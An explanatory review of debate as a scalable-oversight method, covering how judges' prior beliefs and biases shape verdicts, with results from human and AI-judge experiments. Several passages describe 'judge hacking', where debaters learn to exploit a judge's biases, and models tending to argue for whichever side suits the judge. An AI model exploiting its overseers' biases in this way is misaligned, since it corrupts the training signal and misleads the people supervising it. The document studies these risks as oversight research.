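# Judge protocols meant to stop debate verdicts from confirming prior beliefs

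## How a debate verdict can repeat what the judge already believed

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems that know more than the people overseeing them. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question that the judge cannot answer alone, and the judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the answer that seems right. The verdict should depend on the arguments, but judges arrive with opinions. If a judge mostly repeats their prior opinion, the developers learn nothing they could not have learned by asking for that opinion before the debate. Researchers have suggested several ways to prevent this, from recording beliefs in advance to pooling the verdicts of several judges.

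### The debate game and its verdicts

In the 2018 version, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, and the judge first leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge changes sides twice, each time because of an overlooked fact, without having to consider every possible destination.

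The proposal depends on one empirical claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, each debater does best by telling the truth, and the judge can get sound answers to questions far beyond their own competence. Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. With one all-powerful adviser, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle problems whose answers are easy to check (the class NP). With two all-powerful debaters opposing each other, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which includes perfect play in any game of limited length. The analogy assumes that the judge gets the small final checks right, which people may not do.

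Verdicts matter because they are the training signal. The debaters play many games against copies of themselves, and each verdict rewards the winner, which makes similar moves more likely later. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human judges' decisions and using it to judge most debates. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate, so users get the kind of answers the judges rewarded. The *Cognitive Science* research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists people's idiosyncratic priors among the sources of systematic error in such signals. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision.

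A judge's scattered errors mostly slow training down, but errors that follow a pattern are worse because the debaters can learn the pattern. In the 2018 paper's small experiment, for example, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time on random pixels. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. The classifier's mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly widely across the digits, but the lies that still succeeded in debate clustered on 8 and 9, so a liar could aim for those digits. Passing off a 5 as an 8 was particularly easy. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let debaters reveal only inked pixels, so the honest debater could never show a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke.

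Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call this failure judge hacking, in which AI systems learn to exploit a judge's biases and prior beliefs. A false belief that many judges share is easy to exploit. In the 2018 game the debaters choose their own answers, so a judge who will not give up a false answer gives both of them a reason to pick it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) provides some evidence that models already tend to side with the judge. Models that had a description of the judge tended to prefer the side that suited the judge over the side they had favoured beforehand.

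### Consultancy, the usual comparison

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) introduced consultancy, the method that most experiments compare with debate. The judge sees the same two answers as in a debate but talks to only one adviser, the consultant. The consultant must defend an answer chosen at random, which is the correct one half the time. The two take turns, with the judge asking questions and deciding when to stop. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train a model using people's preferences between its answers. In both, a non-expert deals with a single expert whose word they cannot simply take.

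*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three sets of experiments, with human and AI judges, as finding that judges tend to be less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has the wrong answer half the time. In the sessions with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

But a win over consultancy does little to show that judges went beyond their prior beliefs. Suppose 70% of judges would have answered correctly unaided. If they ignore both debaters, they score 70% under debate. If they trust the consultant completely, they score 50% under consultancy, because the consultant is right half the time. Debate then scores 20 points higher even though the judges learned nothing from it.

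In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) used double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer side by side but neither consultant replies to the other. Comparing the results with those from debate measures what rebuttal adds. The measure is imperfect because they trained the consultants to do well in single consultancy, which is a different task from debating.

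In the other variant, open consultancy, the consultant picks its own answer, which is closer to how people use AI systems. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) found that AI judges scored high when the consultant had picked the right answer and low when it had picked the wrong one. They scored lower when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer itself than when the experimenters had assigned it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points to a belief that the assigned version cannot test, which is that a capable system is probably right. If judges assume this, knowing which answer the system favours could bias how they read everything else. This assumption is a prior belief even if the judge knows nothing about the topic.

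### Belief bias and confirmation bias

Irving and colleagues raised the problem of stubborn judges in the original debate proposal, asking what happens if Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Bob may have an honest reply and still lose, because a debate follows a single line of argument and his reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. For example, one topic in Carro and colleagues' experiments was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic airliners or only concerned exploratory research. A judge who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed could reject Bob's evidence that the policy restricted real commercial flights, because that evidence presupposes that the aircraft existed.

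The complexity argument suggests that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can do. Whether people are above that threshold is an open empirical question. In case they are not, the paper lists possible interventions, including a majority vote of several judges, clearer instructions, practice, and setting aside questions that people judge badly. It also warns that strong debaters would learn to influence the judges' bias, which helps if the bias is easier to reduce than to reinforce and hurts otherwise.

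Irving and colleagues use the term "belief bias" for judging an argument by whether its conclusion seems true rather than whether its reasoning holds. "All mammals breathe air, whales breathe air, so whales are mammals" sounds fine to most people because whales are mammals, but the same reasoning would make lizards mammals. Confirmation bias is broader and covers seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes. In a plain debate the debaters supply the evidence, so judges have little chance to seek out evidence that supports their beliefs. They have more chance to do so when they can ask questions or look things up.

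The classic experiment is Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They picked 48 Stanford undergraduates, half firmly for the death penalty and half firmly against it, and showed each student two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and one finding the opposite. The students rated how well each study was conducted, from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the pro-deterrence study 1.5 on average and the other study −1.6. Opponents gave the same studies −2.1 and −0.3. After reading both, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points towards the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points away from it.

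In two experiments, Edwards and Smith (1996, *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*) found that people spent longer on arguments that clashed with their beliefs, did more to refute them, and judged them weaker. A debate judge who reads this way is in effect helping to argue for the side they already believe.

In a set of experiments, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026, in the journal *Cognition*) asked people how true they thought eight political claims were and had them rate one argument about each. The good arguments offered solid statistical or causal evidence. The bad ones used circular reasoning or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. According to Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, agreement with the conclusion affected the ratings about three times as much as the quality of the argument did. The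 result was the same when half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs. In the third experiment, some arguments mixed evidence for both sides. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions of these used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions, and people on each side preferred the version that matched their politics.

The factor of three depends on how bad the bad arguments are. In a companion experiment with 152 Americans, *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) found that going from one end of the belief scale to the other moved ratings by 1.95 points on a six-point scale, while going from an appeal to authority to a good argument moved them by 1.45. The gap between good and bad arguments was about as large among readers who disagreed with the conclusion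 as among those who agreed. So people do notice quality in arguments they disagree with, but they rate those arguments lower overall.

People can rate evidence against their view poorly and still be moved by it. The 1979 study showed every student the same mix of evidence, so it had no comparison group. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reran it with random assignment to different mixes, such as two studies for deterrence, two against, or one of each. The experiment had 686 participants, according to the corrected count in the *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. They rated the studies as one-sidedly as the Stanford students had. Even so, replacing two studies against deterrence with two in favour raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among supporters and opponents alike. Across this and two other experiments,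 on gun control and the minimum wage, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had earlier found that true polarization after mixed evidence happens, but infrequently.

These were surveys with short texts and no opponent, and Guess and Coppock grant that people may behave differently when they are arguing with someone. Still, the results suggest that a judge whose verdict did not change may have listened.

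### A strong prior and a biased reading

A judge can weigh a debate correctly and still vote for the false answer they believed beforehand. Suppose the judge is 90% sure of the false answer, which is odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. Suppose also that the arguments in the debate would be five times as likely if the true answer were correct as if the false one were. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, the judge divides the odds on the false answer by five, which gives 9 to 5. The false answer now has a probability of 9/14, or about 64%, so the judge still votes for it.

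A second judge also starts out 90% sure of the false answer, but discounts unwelcome arguments and reads the same evidence as favouring the truth by only 2 to 1. The odds become 9 to 2, so this judge is still 82% sure of the false answer and reaches the same verdict as the first judge, who is not biased. A third judge with the second one's bias can still get the answer right by being less sure at the start.

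| Judge | Belief in the false answer before | Reads the 5-to-1 evidence as | Belief in the false answer after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior, fair reading | 90% | 5 to 1 | 64% | False answer |
| Strong prior, biased reading | 90% | 2 to 1 | 82% | False answer |
| Weak prior, biased reading | 60% | 2 to 1 | 43% | True answer |

A yes/no verdict therefore cannot show whether the judge was biased, even though the two judges' problems need different remedies. A second, independent argument of the same strength is enough to correct the first judge, lowering their probability for the false answer to 26%. The second judge needs four such arguments before the verdict changes. Making the second judge read fairly only turns them into the first judge, who still decides for the liar in this debate.

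Asking for probabilities before and after the debate would separate the 64% from the 82%, but it would not show which judge was biased, because in a real debate nobody knows that the evidence deserved 5 to 1. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even Lord, Ross and Lepper's finding that two groups moved apart after seeing the same evidence is consistent with unbiased evaluation. Some of what looks like belief bias may also be a milder fault. *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* reports an experiment in which people's inferences on most of the problems fitted the rules of probability better than chance would predict, whether or not the premises were believable. Their usual error was too little confidence in arguments with unbelievable premises. The second judge, who read 5 to 1 as 2 to 1, also had too little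 confidence.

### Counting corrections and reversals

Researchers can measure which way judges change their answers, which is a more modest aim than measuring bias. A correction is a change from the wrong answer to the right one, and a reversal is the opposite. For a given starting accuracy, final accuracy depends only on the difference between the number of corrections and the number of reversals, so two protocols can have the same final accuracy even if one causes many more reversals. For example, if 40 of 100 judges start out right, a protocol that produces 20 corrections and no reversals ends with 60 judges right, and so does one that produces 40 corrections and 20 reversals.

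| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 40 | 40 |
| Corrections (out of 60 initially wrong) | 25 | 18 |
| Reversals (out of 40 initially right) | 9 | 2 |
| Right at the end | 56 | 56 |

Under both protocols, 56% of judges ended up with the right answer. But under A, nearly a quarter of the judges who started with the right answer abandoned it, compared with one in twenty under B. If 70 of the 100 judges had started out right and the same proportions had switched in each direction, accuracy would have fallen to about 67% under A and risen to about 76% under B.

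Accuracy can rise even when the debate hasn't helped the judges. Suppose 40 of 100 judges start with the right answer, and all 100 ignore the debate and toss a coin. About 30 of the 60 wrong judges would switch to the right answer and about 20 of the 40 right judges would switch to the wrong one, raising accuracy from 40% to about 50%. Both groups would switch at the same rate. If a debate gives judges information about the truth, those who start out wrong should switch more often than those who start out right, as they do under both A and B.

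This kind of count needs a record of what each judge thought beforehand, which Carro and colleagues collected in their experiments, as did Rahman and colleagues (2025) in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. With such a record, researchers can test whether a proposed remedy raises corrections without raising reversals, compared with the same debate without the remedy. A remedy that raises both may only have made judges easier to sway. If an experiment instead compares debate plus the remedy with consultancy, any gain could also come from the second adviser or the chance of rebuttal, which consultancy lacks.

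## Asking judges what they believe before the debate

The most direct way to find out whether a judge is repeating a prior belief is to ask for that belief before the judge sees any arguments. The experimenter asks the judge which of the two answers is right and how confident they are, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, then asks again after the debate. Two teams have run experiments like this with human judges, one on COVID-19 and the other on technologies that most people know little about.

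### Uses for a recorded belief

So far, researchers have mainly used judges' recorded prior beliefs to measure how debate changes them. The alternative, which Carro and colleagues describe as the usual approach in earlier work, is to have judges answer the question in a separate condition with no debate. That gives the average accuracy without debate, but it can't show how many judges the debate moved from a wrong answer to a right one and how many it moved the other way.

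Confidence ratings can also show changes too small to alter the verdict. In the worked example above, both judges with a strong prior voted for the liar, although the debate had moved them towards the truth. If developers rewarded the debater the judge moved towards, instead of the one the judge picked, the honest debater would win both debates. But a liar could also win by lowering a judge's confidence in the truth from 95% to 85%, even though that judge's verdict was correct.

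Developers could also use recorded beliefs to assign judges with opposing views to the same question, so that their errors don't all favour one answer. Or they could give a verdict less weight if the judge already leaned strongly towards it.

Asking judges what they believe before the debate might also change how they read it. Writing down an answer and a number might make them aware of their leaning and more careful with arguments that suit it. But it might instead make verdicts repeat prior beliefs more often, because a judge who had only a vague hunch now has an answer on record, and may want to stay consistent with it or feel that changing it means admitting a mistake.

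### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues wanted judges with strong views on both sides of the controversy over COVID-19. They surveyed 650 US residents through Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. They counted people as sceptical if they believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. They shortlisted 158 people who had given clear and consistent answers, and ended up with 68 judges, 34 mainstream and 34 sceptical.

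The judges had to decide whether factual claims were true or false. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks, and another was that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus. The 121 claims came from CheckCOVID, a dataset in which experts labelled each claim by checking it against scientific articles. The researchers used GPT-4o to screen out claims that were vague, out of date or easy to guess from the wording, then reviewed the rest by hand. Each judge received up to 15 claims related to the survey questions they had answered.

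In each session, the judge first marked the claim true or false and rated their confidence. The judge then had three rounds with the AI. GPT-4o played the consultant and both debaters, and in a debate the judge could question either side. The models could cite web pages, including ones with misinformation, but the judge had to rely on what the models wrote about them. At the end, the judge gave a new answer, a new confidence rating and a written reason. A session took about 11 minutes.

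| Judges | Protocol | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. The paper's headline figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, are how much higher final accuracy was under debate than under consultancy. The sceptics' gap was not significant (p = 0.2), and more than half of it was there from the start, because they began the consultancy sessions 2.7 points lower than the debate sessions. It is also uncertain whether debate's advantage over consultancy differs between the two groups (p =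 0.13 in a statistical model that tested for a difference).

The later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, from the NeurIPS machine learning conference, reports the same two COVID-19 gaps. It adds human judges' assessments of climate-change claims, which only AI judges had assessed in the first version. Across the two topics, it reports that debate led consultancy by 4 to 10%. The COVID-19 lead was 10 points, so the climate lead was presumably about 4.

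The published percentages are detailed enough to calculate how often judges changed their answer in each direction. Under debate, judges who started out wrong corrected themselves in 74 of 165 sessions (45%), and judges who started out right reversed in 43 of 283 (15%). Under consultancy, the figures were 79 of 173 (46%) and 85 of 275 (31%). Judges who started out wrong were therefore about equally likely to correct themselves under either protocol, and debate came out ahead because judges who started out right reversed about half as often.

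The consultancy sessions suggest a reason. Judges who started with the right answer switched about half the time when the consultant argued for the false one, and mainstream judges did so about 60% of the time. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance, but about 60% of judges switched across all sessions in which the consultant disagreed with them. In a debate, someone always defends the judge's initial answer, which may have protected the right answers. It could also have protected the wrong ones, but the correction rates show no sign of that.

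A judge's camp is a poor predictor of whether they were initially wrong. Across both protocols, mainstream judges started out right in about 64% of sessions and sceptics in about 61%. Someone's opinion of vaccines doesn't determine whether they think men have more antibodies than women, so the sceptics had no particular reason to get that claim wrong. Because sceptics usually started out right, their improvement is weak evidence of how debate affects someone whose worldview makes the false answer attractive.

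The confidence ratings are a better measure of a strong prior belief. In about half of the debate sessions, the judge started with a confidence of 70 or more. Here is how often judges changed their answer after a debate, by how confident they had been:

| Confidence before the debate | Wrong judges who corrected | Right judges who reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% | 11.8% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% | 20.2% |
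| Strong (70–100) | 33.3% | 13.1% |

Debate corrected a third of judges' confident mistakes, about half the rate for hesitant ones. This difference needn't be bias, since a strong belief takes more evidence to overturn. Consultancy corrected somewhat more of the confident mistakes (41.9%), but its advantage over debate was not significant.

Rahman and colleagues also combined judges' answers and confidence into a single score, which rises when a judge becomes surer of the truth or less sure of a falsehood. The score rose in about 59% of debate sessions and 49% of consultancy sessions. Final verdicts favoured the honest debater in 70% of debates, so rewarding the debater the judge moved towards would have rewarded honesty less often than rewarding the winner of the verdict. In some of the roughly 41% of debates where the score did not rise, though, the judge may not have moved at all. However,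 most of the correct verdicts came from judges who were right before the debate began.

The Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome, improved from 0.272 to 0.231 under debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 under consultancy. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25, so the ratings ended up slightly better than that baseline after debate and a good deal worse after consultancy. The absolute values need some caution because the judges weren't really giving probabilities. A judge who gives their chosen answer a probability below 50% should have chosen the other one, yet before the debate, judges with ratings in the lowest band were right more than half the time. Many probably used a low number to mean "I'm guessing". Comparing the two protocols is safer because both used the same scale.

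A bigger problem is that the researchers did not assign judges to the two protocols at random. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges may have been harder to mislead under any protocol, and they had already done several sessions with a persuasive AI. Their accuracy before the debates was only 1.8 points higher than before the consultancy sessions, so they knew little more about the claims. But debate's main advantage was that judges who started out right kept their answers, and careful, practised judges might do that anyway. The comparison of judges before and after the debates is less affected by this problem, but it covers only the selected judges.

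### Unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues wanted questions with definite answers on which ordinary people would have an opinion but little knowledge. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including controlled nuclear fusion, quantum computers, images of black holes, and supercomputers that perform a billion billion calculations per second (exascale computers). For each one they wrote a true and a false general statement, such as that scientists have or have not yet built an exascale computer. They also wrote ten pairs of specific statements per topic. In one pair, the true statement is that Frontier, a supercomputer from 2022, was the first public exascale computer, and the false one is that it was the first public petascale computer, which would be a thousand times slower. Someone who thinks exascale computers don't exist yet should find the false statement more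 plausible.

Participants first chose between the two general statements. The researchers call those who chose the true one "grounded" and the others "erroneous". Next, participants chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence. They then read a finished debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. After passing an attention check, they answered again. The debaters did not know what the judge believed. Unlike the COVID-19 judges, these participants could not question the debaters, and each judged only one debate, so practice could not affect the results.

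The researchers kept 507 of about 690 participants across five experiments. One tested consultancy, another tested debate, and a third tested debate followed by a question on a related subtopic. In the other two, judges read a debate and then joined a group discussion. The researchers wanted about half the judges in each experiment to hold the true general belief, so when one side outnumbered the other, a script deleted randomly chosen responses from the larger side.

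Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% under debate and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% under consultancy. In the debate condition, 19 judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one and 4 did the reverse. The gain was significant by McNemar's test, which compares those two counts (p = .028). Confidence rose more under consultancy (from 57 to 73) than under debate (from 58 to 68), although only the debate judges had become more accurate.

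The paper gives corrections and reversals as shares of all judges. As shares of the judges who could have made each change, they can be set beside the COVID-19 results:

| | Wrong judges who corrected | Right judges who reversed |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Technologies, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
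| Technologies, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

In both studies, debate corrected no more of the initially wrong judges than consultancy did, but it led far fewer of the initially right ones to abandon their answer. In the technology study, judges under consultancy switched from right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, as they would have if they had switched at random. Under debate, wrong judges switched more than three times as often as right ones, so the arguments did carry information about which answer was right.

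Judges with a false general belief corrected their mistakes about as often as the others did. Of the 36 who were wrong on the specific question before the debate, 13 corrected themselves (36%), compared with 6 of 18 in the other group (33%). Accuracy rose more in the group with the false belief, from 20.0% to 44.4% compared with 61.7% to 70.2%, but almost entirely because more of its judges started out wrong. Neither rise was significant on its own. The numbers are small, but there is no sign that a false belief about the whole topic made judges more stubborn about the specific question.

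In the third experiment, judges answered a question, read a debate about it, and then answered a different question on the same topic. For instance, after a debate about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s, the final question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Anyone who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed should find this easier. Accuracy was 50.56% on the first question and 58.43% on the second, which was not significantly above chance. Carro and colleagues note that judges did about as well here as after a debate on the question itself (57.6%), and suggest that the benefit of debate carries over. The margin of error on that comparison runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so the benefit could carry over completely or not at all.

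Less confident judges may also have gained more. The researchers pooled judges from several of the debate experiments and split them into low and high confidence in three ways. Each time, the less confident judges gained about 4 points more than the others, but none of the differences was significant (all p > .15). The COVID-19 results show a larger effect in the same direction, at least for judges who started out wrong.

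### A low starting point and weak beliefs

The debate judges' starting accuracy was 41.3%, below the 50% that guessing would give, partly because the researchers deliberately made the false statements plausible. Of the judges who held the false general belief, 80% also chose the false specific statement, but only 62% of those with the true general belief chose the true one. In the question about supersonic airliners, for example, the false statement is partly true. It describes the United States funding research into supersonic passenger flight and then giving up, and the government did pay for the development of such an aircraft until Congress stopped the money in 1971. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

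Luck may be another reason, since the other four groups answered the same kind of questions and all started between 50.5% and 52.0%. Two of these groups can serve as a check, because their members also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with anyone. One group rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%, and neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests. Combining these two groups with the original debate group gives 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of the 167 who started out wrong, 58 corrected themselves, and of the 157 who started out right, 25 reversed. The combined gain is 10 points rather than 16, but it comes from more than three times as many people and is less likely to be due to chance.

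The starting point also matters because a group with many wrong judges has more to gain. Suppose a share *s* of judges start out right, a share *c* of the wrong ones correct themselves and a share *r* of the right ones reverse. Accuracy stays the same if the two flows cancel out:

(1 − *s*) × *c* = *s* × *r*, so *s* = *c* / (*c* + *r*)

Using the rates from the 324 judges (35% and 16%), the break-even point is about 69%. Debate would improve a group that started below that and harm one that started above it. The COVID-19 rates give about 75%. These are rough estimates, because people who know more about a subject are probably harder to mislead, which would lower *r* and raise the break-even point. Still, a 16-point gain for a group that started at 41% doesn't mean that debate would help a group that is already right 75% of the time.

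Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar topics. The questions people feel most strongly about, such as political ones, often have no agreed answer to score judges against. Earlier research also links confirmation bias to familiarity with a topic, and Carro and colleagues thought debate might work better where people's beliefs are weak. The judges' beliefs do seem to have been weak, since their confidence before the debate averaged 58 out of 100. Treated as a probability, that gives odds of about 1.4 to 1, so a wrong judge would change sides after arguments that favoured the truth by only 1.5 to 1. A wrong judge who was 90% sure would need arguments that favoured the truth by more than 9 to 1.

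Neither study therefore isolates the judge people worry about most, one who is very confident and wrong because of a belief they care about. The COVID-19 judges had strong opinions, but these had little effect on which claims they got wrong. In the technology study, people's general belief did steer them towards the right or wrong answer, but they weren't very attached to it. The closest match is the COVID-19 debates in which the judge started out wrong with a confidence of 70 or more, which works out at 69 sessions with 23 corrections, but some of those judges may have been sure about a claim without caring about it.

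### Whether asking changes the verdict

Both studies show how recorded beliefs can be used for measurement. They don't show that asking for them makes judges better, because both teams asked every judge. The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% in the COVID-19 debates could have been larger or smaller if nobody had asked for an answer beforehand. Comparing debate with consultancy doesn't isolate the effect of asking, since the consultancy judges also gave an answer first. Neither study had a group that answered twice without an AI arguing in between, so some of the corrections may have come from people thinking about the question again.

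Because of the same gap, we can't tell whether giving an answer first made some judges reluctant to change it. Judges clearly can still change their answers. About a quarter did so after a debate in both studies, and after consultancy 37% did so on COVID-19 and 43% on technologies. Any reluctance would prevent reversals as well as corrections, so it might partly explain the low reversal rates under debate, though the consultancy judges had also answered first and reversed much more often.

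Deans-Browne and Singmann's experiments on political arguments, described above, come closer to testing the idea that people read unfairly because they have stated a belief. Half the participants rated the arguments before anyone asked for their own beliefs, and they showed just as much belief bias as the rest, which counts against the idea. The result may not carry over to debate verdicts, because the participants rated the quality of a single argument, whereas a debate judge answers the same question twice and can see that a different second answer is a change of mind.

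The experiment with a related subtopic offers another indirect comparison. Its judges had not yet answered the final question, so they had no specific answer to defend, but they did about as well as the judges who answered the same question twice. They had also read no arguments about the final question, which may have offset any benefit of not having committed to an answer. They may also have wanted to stay consistent with the general statement they had chosen at the start.

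Researchers could run a simple, direct test by showing the same debates to two randomly assigned groups of judges and asking only one group for an answer and a confidence rating beforehand. Both groups should start out about equally accurate, so any difference in final accuracy would come from the asking. If asking reduced switches from wrong to right and from right to wrong by similar amounts, overall accuracy might barely change. The researchers should therefore look separately at questions that most people get wrong and questions that most people get right. Commitment to an initial answer would lower accuracy on the first kind and raise it on the second. The main obstacle is the number of judges needed. If about 58% of judges end up right, reliably detecting a 10-point difference takes roughly 380 judges per group, and a 5-point difference takes about 1,500. Carro and colleagues had 507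 participants across all five experiments.

Until someone runs such a test, developers who want a record of prior beliefs without the possible side effect can question different people. A random sample from the same pool of judges could answer the questions without seeing a debate, while the real judges see the debate without being asked first. Comparing the two groups' answers would show how far debate moves judges as a group. The sample's answers would also show which questions people tend to get wrong, which is where a dishonest debater has the most to gain. But developers could no longer see when a debate corrected or reversed an individual judge's view, or adjust a verdict for what that judge had believed. A survey some time before the debate might preserve some of this information. Rahman and colleagues, for example, collected the COVID-19 judges' general views during recruitment. But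 the survey categories in that study barely predicted who would be wrong about a claim, so the survey questions would have to be much closer to the disputed one.

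## AI judges that are given a belief

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and the human studies so far are too small to detect modest effects. Many researchers therefore use models as judges. Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls across nine sets of questions for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 verdicts from models, about 150 times as many as from people.

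Models also let researchers control the prior belief. People who think exascale computers exist probably differ in other ways from people who don't, such as how much science news they read. A model can judge the same debate twice, once given a true belief and once given a false one, so a consistent difference between the verdicts must come from the belief.

Researchers have to supply the false belief because models usually answer correctly on their own. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, chose the right statement about 85% of the time on Carro and colleagues' technology questions before reading any debate, which left few mistakes for a debate to correct.

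### Three ways to instil a belief

The simplest way to give an AI judge a belief is through a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Carro and colleagues told the model that it was a judge with a prior belief about the topic, stated the belief, and instructed it to "respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions".

Another method is to describe a whole person. In the second study of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues built each persona from a real participant. The prompt gave the person's age, gender, education, religion and politics, and their yes/no answers to 13 questions about COVID-19, such as whether the virus was man-made. Carro and colleagues also tried personas, but built theirs from random attributes and added them to the stated belief.

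The third method changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Carro and colleagues had small open models answer 50 science questions in character, for example as an astronomer or as a sceptic with a fear of flying. Subtracting the average activations of the ordinary assistant from those of the character gave a direction **v** for each layer. While the model judged a debate, they adjusted its activations **h** at eight layers:

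**h** ← **h** − **v** · min(⟨**h**, **v**⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨**h**, **v**⟩ measures how far the activations point towards the character. If this value is below the threshold τ, the formula raises it to τ, and otherwise changes nothing. The researchers call this persona capping.

To check whether a judge had adopted a belief, the researchers asked it the specific question before the debate and counted how often its answer matched the belief. A method with no effect would score 50%, because the judge would give the same answer under both opposing beliefs and match only one of them. In the open models, persona capping alone scored 58%, the system prompt 76%, and all three methods together 79%. Capping's weak result is unsurprising, since a fear of flying has little bearing on beliefs about exascale computers. In the commercial models, the system prompt scored about 87%. People's own general and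 specific beliefs matched 67% of the time.

### Personas built from the COVID-19 judges

Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o play the personas and judge debates on the COVID-19 claims. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters had a description of the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time. Without a persona, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, 70.7%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that persona judges could help supervise advanced AI.

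However, the persona judges also had stricter instructions about evidence. Their prompt required them to count evidence as verified only if it came with a source address, and to challenge claims that lacked one. The default judges' prompt had a looser instruction to consider how well the debaters used their sources. This difference could account for some or all of the persona judges' 8.7-point advantage over default GPT-4o. The comparison also covers only final accuracy, so it can't show whether the debate corrected the persona judges or whether they already had the right answers before it.

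Personas did not make GPT-4o's debate verdicts more like those of the people it was imitating. It agreed with the human verdict on 66.1% of claims with a persona and 67.9% without one. Judges who are usually right will agree on some claims by chance, even if their mistakes are unrelated. For a judge with 78% accuracy and one with 70%, this chance level is about 61%. The persona judges were only about 5 points above it, while the default judges were about 10 points above their own chance level of 58%. Under consultancy, however, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

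### Claude Sonnet 4 on unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues got much less encouraging results. Their AI judges read debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, as the human judges had, with each question debated in both speaking orders. Claude Sonnet 4 gave about 200 verdicts for each row of this table:

| Protocol | Belief given to the judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
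| Debate | True | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Debate | False | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Consultancy | True | 92.0% | 75.0% |
| Consultancy | False | 11.0% | 21.0% |
| Debate, then a related question | True | 88.9% | 96.5% |
| Debate, then a related question | False | 14.7% | 5.6% |

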